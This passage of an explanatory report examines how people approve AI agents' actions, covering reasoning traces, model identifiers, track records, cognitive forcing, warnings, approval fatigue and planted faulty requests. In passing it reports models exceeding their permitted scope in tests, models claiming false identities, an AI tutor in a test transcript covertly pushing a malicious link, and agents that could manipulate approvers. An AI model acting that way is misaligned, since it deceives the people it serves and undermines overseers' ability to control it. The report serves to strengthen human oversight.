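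| Bansal and colleagues | Explanations raised accuracy on wrongly judged book reviews | Fair, if people could see those errors unaided |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers | Good |
| Park and colleagues | People noticed missing steps least often | Good, because the text offers nothing to check |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Easier navigation did not help people find more errors | Poor, unless the easy checks were the wrong ones |
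| *Beyond Accuracy* | Detailed traces made language models stricter | Mixed, because labels helped but persuasion did not occur |

The hypothesis also fits two results described earlier, in which the extra material people saw did not point to independent evidence. Charts of a model's inputs did not help people judge its census predictions, and longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising right answers.

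In Magentic-UI's second study, the specification summary had the best results but took the longest, and participants opened the full trace more often with it than with the other formats. It seems to have worked by giving people more to check, rather than by saving them time. A quicker check isn't necessarily better, and a slower format may be worth using if mistakes have serious consequences.

The hypothesis will also survive almost any result if researchers can decide after an experiment that the easy checks were the wrong ones. A fair test would estimate, before anyone took part, how much effort each check takes and how likely it is to reveal the fault, and would then record what participants opened. Few studies do this. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that nearly every experiment measured reliance, but few measured whether people had become sceptical or had verified anything.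 As a result, when overreliance falls, researchers often have to assume that checking was the reason.

For approvers, the harm in the formula is the harm they expect to bear or care about. The maze results suggest that approvers would check more when the stakes are higher, so a persuasive trace may matter less for a deletion that could get the approver fired than for a routine payment from someone else's budget. Traces also often omit influences that changed the model's answer, and an approver can't check for those influences by reading the trace.

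In the table case, the agent's request could link its claim about 90 days to the query log. If the link opens only the last 90 days of the log, the approver can confirm the claim in seconds but won't see the billing job, which last read the table 91 days ago. A link to the full log would take about as long to follow, and the approver would see the billing job first.

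## What a model identifier tells an approver

A model identifier describes only the system that proposed an action, whereas a reasoning trace at least concerns the action itself. In the table case, the request would carry the same model name whether or not a billing job still needed the table. The name can help the approver only by indicating how reliable such requests usually are, and it leaves out much of what determines their reliability.

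### Model, version, agent and record

A request can identify its source at several levels. The record in the last row is invented.

| Level | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | GPT-6 Astra | Which release ran, and with what instructions and tools |
| Model version | A dated release of that model | The instructions, tools and surrounding software |
| Deployed agent | The company's database clean-up agent | How well it has handled deletions |
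| Record on this type of action | 31 of 40 past deletions needed no correction | Whether this deletion resembles the earlier ones |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session, because different instructions or an attacker can make two sessions of the same system behave differently. People can use the identifier to look up other information, such as past incidents involving that instance, that version or every version, much as they can use an aircraft's tail number to look up that aircraft's history.

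The model version can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra exceeded its scope in some of the AISI runs described earlier, so a score of zero applies only to the conditions of the test.

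### One model in two test harnesses

The software around a model can change its performance as much as a new version does. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It used two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

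| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. The model's name is the same in all twelve cells. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar earlier case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol improved when its harness retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

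These games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, so other tasks may show smaller gaps. Database work can depend on memory too. If an agent notes early that some jobs run quarterly and the runtime discards that note, the agent may later propose the deletion without considering it.

A model's reputation can also partly reflect its harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. An approver who remembered those figures would overestimate how much of the improvement came from the model.

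One model name can cover measurably different systems, depending on which company hosts the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that offered the same model at different numerical precision, which affects running costs. Using eight responses, a test distinguished the two versions of one Qwen model perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) and two DeepSeek services less well (0.67). The services differed in more than precision, so the cause is unclear.

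### Asking the model what it is

A model asked for its name can only repeat what it learned in training or what its instructions say, and both can be wrong. It can't inspect its own files to check. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists giving the wrong name as one of several kinds of "identity confusion", along with claiming another model's abilities or pointing users to another model's documentation.

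In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for instance by hiding a question about the model's developer in a story or picture. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each model and used another model to judge the answers. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that models pick up false identities when developers train them on other models' output.

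They also expect models to identify themselves adequately when asked directly, which is closer to what a request form would do. But a direct answer may still be too vague. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. A family name would not be enough for a company to find every action by one faulty version. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models even named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

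### What the runtime can attest

The runtime is a better source because it calls the model service itself. It can write the model's name and version into the request and sign them, so the approver does not have to rely on the agent's account. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the runtime can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files to show exactly which ones it loaded.

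Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that an identifier system has to resist. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the approver, invent one and attribute it to the runtime, or attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. A plain text name protects against none of these, since anyone can copy it. Encrypted connections and signatures help against the first two, but preventing the third requires a verifiable link between the identifier and the particular request. The approver also has to trust whoever issued the identifier.

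*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. Many agents now use an API key, a string that doesn't prove who is calling a service because anyone who holds it can use it. In October, NIST published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they require each agent to be traceable to whoever launched it and its actions to be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project is still collecting comments.

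These measures can show which agent sent a request without showing which model produced it. When a company rents a model, its runtime can identify the model only from what the provider reports, and the provider has reasons to use a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mentions saving money with a smaller or compressed model and moving requests away from an overloaded one.

The best evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services sold by three such resellers. It compared each service's answers with the characteristic answers of known models, and 11 of the 24 failed this check. Three more differed substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the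 resellers. These tests are probabilistic and can't prove which model ran, and the results don't apply to official providers or other resellers.

An approver can't detect substitution by reading one request. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that looks for responses the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. Its simulated audits used 200 responses, about 10% of them from a substitute. The test caught DeepSeek substitutes essentially every time. When an earlier release, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the service and settings. The test therefore works worst on the kind of swap that would make a version number wrong. It also requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models.

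Specialised hardware may eventually provide better evidence. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that could let a provider prove which model it ran. Without such proof, the signature on a rented model's name shows only what the provider claimed and that nobody has changed the claim since.

### Reputation and the single request

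Even an accurate model name could mislead approvers if they judge a particular request by the model's general reputation. There is little direct evidence on this. Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed studies of people using AI advisors backed by an organisation, call the effect of a branded interface "understudied". They argue that marketing a tool as reliable or already vetted can make users treat its answers as checked, but they cite no experiment that measures this.

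The review includes attempts to lower an AI system's reputation. In a trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used diagnostic advice. In another study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. General opinions of a system may therefore affect individual decisions less than one would expect, though a warning may not influence people in the same way as a famous name.

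Neither the studies in that review nor the experiments on scores and traces described earlier varied the model's name in an approval request. They therefore don't show whether a well-known name makes approvers more lenient, though that is plausible. An experimenter could test this by giving two comparable groups of approvers identical requests under different model names.

If every request in a queue comes from the same model, the model's name can't help the approver tell sound requests from faulty ones. It can only make the approver stricter or more lenient with all of them. If requests come from different models, the name can help a little. Suppose model A sends 100 requests, of which 95 are sound, and model B sends 100, of which 80 are sound. Ranking the requests by name alone would give an AUROC of only 0.67. Even this requires the approver to know how often each model is right about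 that kind of action, which the name doesn't show.

### Audit, recall and routing

An identifier is more clearly useful to people who review many requests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) says audit trails should tie actions unambiguously to an agent's identity, and that operators should be able to isolate a compromised agent and revoke its access. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents. If each sub-agent's identifier links to the agent that created it, an investigator can trace them all.

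Recalling a defective version requires only a log of which version took each action. For new requests, the runtime can warn approvers about the defect, for example by marking every date-based request from a version that misreads date ranges. Approvers would then know what to check, while a bare version number would help only those who remembered the fault. Such warnings have some support. Blanchard and colleagues report on a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

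Routing depends more on the agent's task than on its model. In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a guest article for Biometric Update, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an imaginary employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The request should go to the person with authority over that dashboard. After approval, a separate service grants the access, using the details in the workflow's record instead of the agent's description. If the agent had borrowed an administrator's account, the log would show only that account, and nobody could tell who had wanted the access or approved it.

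In all of these uses, software can read the identifier from the log or the request's metadata. The approver would need to see it only if there were something specific to know about that model or agent.

### A track record in place of a name

A record such as "31 of 40 past deletions needed no correction" is closer to what an approver needs, because it concerns this agent and this kind of action. It can also show that a confidence score is inflated. An agent that was right 93% of the time would need about three corrections in 40 deletions, but this one needed nine.

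The record can help the approver decide how strict to be. The signal detection model described earlier gives the best threshold for an approver with a d′ of 1.53 when approving a faulty request does ten times as much harm as refusing a sound one. If 93% of requests are sound, that threshold is c = −0.19, which is slightly lenient. If 31 in 40 are sound, it is +0.70, which is fairly strict. But the same record would appear on every deletion the agent requested, so it shares the name's main weakness of not showing which deletions are faulty.

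The 77.5% success rate in those 40 deletions is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 88%. If another agent succeeded in 36 of 40, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even after 40 deletions without a correction, a failure rate of 7% is still plausible. In the earlier example of a $10,000 billing failure, skipping the check made sense only if fewer than 0.2% of deletions were faulty. Supporting that with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 deletions without a failure.

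Each change of model or runtime makes older results less relevant. If the company replaced the model after the 35th deletion, only five describe the current agent. One compromise is to give the older record limited weight:

estimated success rate = (s + m × p) / (n + m)

Here s is the number of successes in n actions by the new version, p is the older version's success rate, and m is the number of new actions that the older record should count for. With five successes in five, an older rate of 77.5% and m = 10, the estimate is 85%, compared with 100% from the new actions alone. The choice of m is a judgement, but the large differences between versions of Kimi and Qwen are a reason to keep it small, at least until the company knows how much its own agent changes between versions.

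More data wouldn't help if the earlier actions were of a different kind. Suppose the 40 deletions divide as follows:

| Tables deleted | Needed no correction | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other program had read the table in the past year | 29 | 30 | 97% |
| Another program had read it in the past year | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 31 | 40 | 77.5% |

The overall rate describes neither group well, and an agent could improve it by deleting more tables that are obviously safe to delete. A single trust score, like the one in Sato's format, would hide the same problem unless the request also listed the actions the score covered.

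"Needed no correction" can also mean that nobody has noticed a fault yet. A deletion that breaks a quarterly job may look successful for nearly three months. The record also leaves out refused requests, which can inflate the success rate, as in the earlier payments example.

A good record therefore has to state the number and kind of actions, the period and the version. In the table case, the runtime could choose between 97% and 20% only after checking whether another program had read the table in the past year. That check would also find the billing job, so the approver would no longer need the record to decide.

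## Whether better request design can prevent overtrust

Designers have proposed several ways to keep the useful parts of a request while making careless approval less likely. A few of these reduced overreliance in experiments, but most of those experiments tested people taking advice on short tasks. Most of the proposals take up the approver's time, so their value depends on how many requests the approver receives.

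### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

An approver who reads the agent's conclusion first may never form one of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely think through each AI recommendation and its explanation, and instead settle on a general rule about when to follow the AI. They tested a remedy from medical decision-making called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions to make people think. One version asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, a second made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request.

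In an experiment with 199 participants making decisions about nutrition, cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. The comparison pooled several interventions, so it is weaker evidence that deciding first works on its own. Participants also rated the cognitive forcing versions less favourably. The benefit was larger on average for people with a high "need for cognition", who are more inclined to make a mental effort. An organisation that adopted cognitive forcing might therefore annoy most of its approvers and mainly help those who already like to check things.

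Later work supports the general idea but does not retest deciding first. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the reader. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In the table case, a partial explanation might name the query log as the agent's source, link to it, and leave the approver to find the last read, which would lead them to the billing job.

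Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't eliminate overreliance. In the experiment with city photos described earlier, everyone answered first, but people with the overconfident AI still switched to 41% of its wrong answers. An approval request has to name the action, so approvers can at best judge that action before they see the agent's confidence and reasons.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend this step for people who oversee agents, partly because it leaves a record for auditors. They also suggest asking approvers short questions at risky moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. In the table case, a good answer would be that no program uses the table less often than every 90 days, and an approver who identified that assumption would probably check it. But a busy approver could type "none" every time, and the paper reports no experiment on whether such questions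 help.

Recording a provisional decision would also let an operator measure how the agent's reasons affect approvers' decisions. Suppose approvers see 50 requests that later turn out to be faulty, and provisionally approve 30 and refuse 20. After reading the agent's reasons, they change 8 of the refusals to approvals and 3 of the approvals to refusals. They now approve 35 faulty requests instead of 30, so the reasons made their decisions on these requests worse overall. The operator would need the same figures for sound requests to know whether the reasons are worth showing.

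### Asking smaller questions

People might also judge more independently if they answered specific questions about an action instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's overall answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on tasks including factual questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI model was GPT-5-mini, and the participants were non-experts recruited from an online platform.

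The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 items in the main test, while the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best rules for choosing between the two by their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to detect reliably. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which items those were. On the deception transcripts, every confidence measure the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

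The researchers then collected human answers on the items where the model was least confident. The test set had 122 such items, and the model was right on 46 of them. One group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Another group saw the question broken into smaller ones, about nine on average. This group had to answer the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer.

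| Help given to participants | Correct when the model was right (46 items) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 items) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| The model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the model's top two answers produced a significant gain only on items the model had got right. When the model was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The suggestions did not make people less accurate on those items, which they got wrong about four times in five even without help, although Xu and colleagues interpret the 61% figure as overreliance. The gain was 12 percentage points larger on items the model got right than on items it got wrong, but this difference is uncertain, as a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −2 to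 26 points.

A more practical worry is that the human effort added almost nothing to accuracy. People who saw the top two answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. People and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 53% of the time, but nobody had a good way to tell whose answer to use.

The smaller questions produced no significant gain in either group of items. They failed on all 17 deception transcripts, while the majority answer without help was right on 9. On the other 105 items, the majority answer was right 36 times with the smaller questions and 34 times without help.

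The deception failures came from the choice of questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. An agent that divided the table decision into smaller questions could make the same mistake. It could ask whether anything has read the table in the past 90 days, which has a reassuring answer, instead of asking which programs use the table and how often each one runs, which would reveal the billing job. Someone other than the agent should therefore write the questions.

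Even the successes don't clearly support asking people smaller questions. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 6 to 10 of 16 items, but participants had to answer only 0.5% of the questions, so the improvement came mainly from the model. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants could see the model's answers. According to its analysis, they could not, but according to its description of the interface, each smaller question appeared with the AI's answer. The study therefore can't show whether hiding those answers reduces overreliance.

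Xu and colleagues removed the AI's reasoning from the deception transcripts because it would have made the deception too easy for both people and AI systems to detect. This is one reason to show reasoning traces, and it fits the earlier evidence that traces reveal bad intentions better than honest mistakes.

### Warnings and uncertainty highlighting

General warnings that AI can make mistakes are easy to add to a request, but Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. This isn't surprising, because a warning that appears on every request can't show which ones are faulty. It could help approvers tell faulty requests from sound ones only by prompting them to look for other evidence, and people who see the same warning forty times a day will probably stop reading it.

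Their review includes an experiment by Bo and colleagues that compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. One added a disclaimer, another highlighted parts of the answer, and the third only implied the answer, so people had to work it out. The experiment measured appropriate reliance as well as overreliance, so a warning that made people distrust all the advice would not count as a success.

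Highlighting is more specific than a disclaimer because it can mark the words where the model's confidence is lowest. Blanchard and colleagues report that it has changed people's behaviour, but doubt that organisations will want to draw attention to weaknesses in their own systems. An employer approving its own agents' actions has less reason to be reluctant than a company advising customers.

Highlighting still depends on the model's ability to identify its possible errors. In the table case, the agent's claim is true, and software can't highlight a billing job that the request never mentions. A warning about this type of request, such as "this agent often overlooks jobs that run less than once a month", would be more useful. But somebody would have to discover that weakness first, and could then have the runtime check for such jobs automatically.

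An organisation might also add a warning to protect itself from liability, but that protection appears limited. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Independent checks

Unlike the Amazon guidance described earlier, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* covers confidence scores. It distinguishes between reviewers who evaluate a recommendation and reviewers who decide whether to allow a high-risk action. Someone evaluating a recommendation can use the agent's confidence, because a low score suggests that the recommendation may be wrong. The score is less useful for deciding whether to allow an action, because the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it had assessed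 as wrong. AWS advises developers to give the second kind of reviewer, an approver in the sense used here, signals from systems that are independent of the agent.

AWS's argument about confidence is slightly too strong. If company policy sends a person two proposed deletions, one at 60% confidence and the other at 99%, the difference could still be informative. But agents' scores barely distinguished correct from incorrect patches among the finished software patches described earlier. AWS's advice is sensible for agents like those, even if its reason doesn't hold for every agent.

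AWS recommends several kinds of independent signal, which would have different effects in the table case.

| Signal | What it examines | Likely result in the table case |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Whether the action departs from the agent's usual behaviour | No alert if the agent often deletes tables |
| Manipulation warning | Whether the input looks like an attack | No alert, because nobody is attacking |
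| Policy check | Whether the action breaks a written rule | An alert only if a rule protects tables that scheduled jobs use |
| Similar past decisions | What happened with comparable requests | Reassuring if earlier deletions caused no visible trouble |

For recommendations, AWS also suggests a grounding score, which measures whether the source material the agent received supports its answer. The agent's claim would score well because 90 days of the log support it, so even a check that is separate from the agent can rely on the same incomplete evidence.

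The value of a check therefore depends on whether it misses the same faults as the approver. Suppose an approver misses 40% of faulty requests, a check also misses 40%, and the approver refuses whatever the check flags. If the misses are unrelated, only 16% of faulty requests get through (0.4 × 0.4). If the check and the approver both rely on the same 90 days of the log, they might miss exactly the same requests, and 40% would still get through.

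Xu and colleagues found some evidence that people and AI systems miss different things. In transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging a task, people were better at detecting familiar signs of fraud, such as misuse of social media, while the model was better at detecting departures from instructions, such as allocating the wrong amount of money. The researchers found this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it suggests how to divide the work but doesn't show that the division would succeed.

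AWS also proposes that automated evaluators measure things a reviewer couldn't easily verify in the time available. An evaluator isn't needed for something the reviewer can check in ten seconds. However, the page cites no evidence that approvers make better decisions with any of these signals.

### Neutral wording

Sato's draft is designed to remove persuasion from the request. When an approver chooses among options, the runtime must list them in random or alphabetical order, each with a plain summary of its consequences. A classifier looks for evaluative adjectives, urgent language and framing that exaggerates the losses on one side. If it finds any in a summary written by the agent, the runtime substitutes its own summary and logs both versions.

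Even with the substitution, the approver still sees the agent's confidence level and its description of its goal. Sato recognises that a manipulative agent could use the goal description to exploit an approver's biases. The main defence is to record this text before the request goes out, so that an auditor can examine it later. The runtime may also mark one option as recommended, which seems to conflict with the effort to keep the list neutral.

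Some requests are urgent, and some losses really are one-sided. If a summary says the deletion "will permanently stop the billing run tomorrow", a classifier might mistake that for pressure, but the approver needs to know it. The neutral summary "This action will delete the table" leaves out the effect on billing.

Sato's draft is a specification and contains no test of whether neutral wording improves decisions. The closest evidence is the experiment on flawed reasoning described earlier. Participants reported errors somewhat less often when the wording was confident, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. Neutral wording therefore seems worth having mainly as a precaution against manipulation, and would probably do little about a mistaken but politely written request.

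### The number of requests

All these remedies become less useful as the number of requests grows. In Sato's example, a procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. If the approver spent two minutes forming an independent view of each, reviewing them all would take 94 minutes, longer than they took to arrive. Reviewing 10 requests would take 20 minutes.

The best-known figures on volume come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that asking users before each command or file change leads to approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic considers this a sign that review can become habitual, but adds that most prompts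 are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with very different kinds of approver, as these invented examples show.

| Approver | Sound requests approved | Faulty requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Pays no attention | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Catches every fault but is too strict | 970 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 97% |

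To distinguish them, an operator has to know which requests were faulty. In one test where this was known, reported by the software blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

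If these figures are right, they are the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent. But they are second-hand, and they support a product decision that Anthropic had already made. A full comparison requires the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch all the dangerous ones. If the testers approved safe commands 97% of the time, as users do with prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 1.53 for the approver in the invented test of 100 requests without the extra field.

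According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The blog infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but users can also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the gap alone doesn't measure attention.

Anthropic lets the classifier handle most approvals, and the company says this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the number of requests people must review. An organisation can specify which actions an agent may take without asking, have software check properties that require no judgement, and let the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. In the table case, the agent could propose a month's deletions as one list. If the approver sorted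 the list by each table's last known user, the table used by the billing job would stand out among those that no program had ever read. But a table in a list of 200 might get even less attention than one in its own request.

### Detecting a tired approver

Sato's draft has the runtime watch for fatigue and stop the approver from approving. It calculates a readiness score from 0 to 1 as a weighted average of five parts, with these default weights:

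readiness = 0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × written reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional signals

Each part is 1 when there is no sign of trouble and 0 when the sign is strongest. For instance, the speed part falls to 0 when decisions take less than three seconds, and the variety part falls to 0 after ten identical decisions in a row. If the total drops below 0.40 and the approver shows another sign of fatigue, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each, the runtime blocks further approvals for 30 minutes by default.

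An approver can easily avoid triggering a rest. One who has just started work, shows no emotional signs, and approves everything in under three seconds without writing any reasons scores 0.35, low enough to trigger a rest. If the same approver pastes a stock sentence into the reasons box each time, the score rises to 0.55 and the approver can continue.

Another of Sato's rules could prevent an approver's required rest when it should apply. To stop an attacker from deliberately tiring out an approver, the runtime must raise an alert instead of enforcing the rest if more than 40% of the requests that lowered the score came from one agent session in the past 15 minutes. In the procurement example, a single agent sends all the requests. Depending on how an implementer reads the rule, the runtime might treat that agent as a suspected attacker and let the tired approver continue.

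Review times are informative mainly when they are very short. An approver who decides in three seconds can't have opened the query log and read it. A long review is much less informative, because the approver may have read the wrong thing or been distracted. In the tests of agent-verification interfaces described earlier, participants often spent several minutes on an answer and still accepted many wrong ones.

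Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking at changes instead, such as whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns could reveal fatigue, but an approver might also get faster through practice, and might disagree with the agent less because the agent has improved. Approvers can adapt to what their managers measure. If a company rewards long reviews, some will leave the window open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

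### Planted faulty requests

An operator can measure an approver's vigilance directly by planting requests it knows to be faulty and counting how many the approver refuses. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests canaries, and suggest that an approver who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The runtime has to recognise planted requests so that it does not carry them out if the approver consents.

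The counts are imprecise without many planted requests. An approver who catches 12 of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take around 92 planted requests. If the operator plants one for every 50 real requests, the approver would have to handle 4,600 real requests to reach that precision. Combining the counts of ten approvers would be ten times as fast, but it would measure the team's catch rate rather than any one person's.

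It would be unfair to judge an approver on a few misses, because someone who catches 1 of 3 planted requests has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 91% for their true catch rate. A miss could still be a reasonable prompt for a break, since an unnecessary break does little harm.

The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Almost anyone would refuse to delete the whole customer database, so a high catch rate on requests like that wouldn't show whether approvers notice a quarterly job that falls just outside a 90-day window. An approver who refused everything would catch every planted fault, so the operator should also check how often the approver refuses sound requests.

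Planting faulty requests could improve approvers' judgement as well as measure it. An operator can tell approvers at once that a planted request was faulty and what they should have noticed. This kind of immediate feedback helped people in the experiment with moving dots. If 1% of real requests are faulty, adding one planted request for every 50 real ones would also nearly triple the share of faulty requests in the queue, which might make approvers more alert. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on people who approve agents' actions. Approvers might also start to assume that strange requests are probably tests, which would be dangerous if they approved them to save time.

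Mitchell and colleagues point out that canaries, breaks, rotation and audits have an advantage over better explanations, because they don't depend on the approver's judgement at the moment of decision. The same is true of two changes they propose to the approver's role. The person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval, and the organisation shouldn't set output targets that punish careful review. They cite supporting research, mostly from other settings, but don't test these ideas on approvers.

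### The table request, rewritten

A request for the table deletion that applied these remedies could look like this:

| Part of the request | Rewritten version | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Delete this table. The deletion cannot be undone. Alternative: archive the table." | No experiment on neutral wording in approvals |
| Use of the table | "Last read 91 days ago by the quarterly billing job", from the database's own log, with a link to the full log | Indirect, from experiments on sources and on errors that are easy to see |
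| The approver's own view | The approver records a provisional decision before opening the agent's reasons | Experiments on cognitive forcing with AI advice |
| Question to the approver | "Which programs use this table, and how often do they run?" | No significant gain from smaller questions in the only test described here |
| Confidence score | Hidden until the provisional decision, then labelled as the agent's own unchecked estimate | Some, for the delay; none for the label |
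| Model name | In the log only | None |
| General warning | Left out | Weak and mixed effects |

Asking for a provisional decision has the most direct experimental support, but it might not prevent this mistake. An approver who knew nothing about the billing job could provisionally approve the proposed deletion and then find the agent's reason reassuring.

The line from the database log would help far more, because it contains the fact that decides the case. The evidence that it would help is less direct, and comes mainly from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and the study of clickable sources, both described earlier. Nobody in those studies approved an agent's action. The log line is also only this helpful because somebody knew what to look up.

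An operator who knows to check the last read can have the runtime do so before sending the request. The runtime could then send the deletion back to the agent with a note about the billing job, leaving the approver one fewer request to read.
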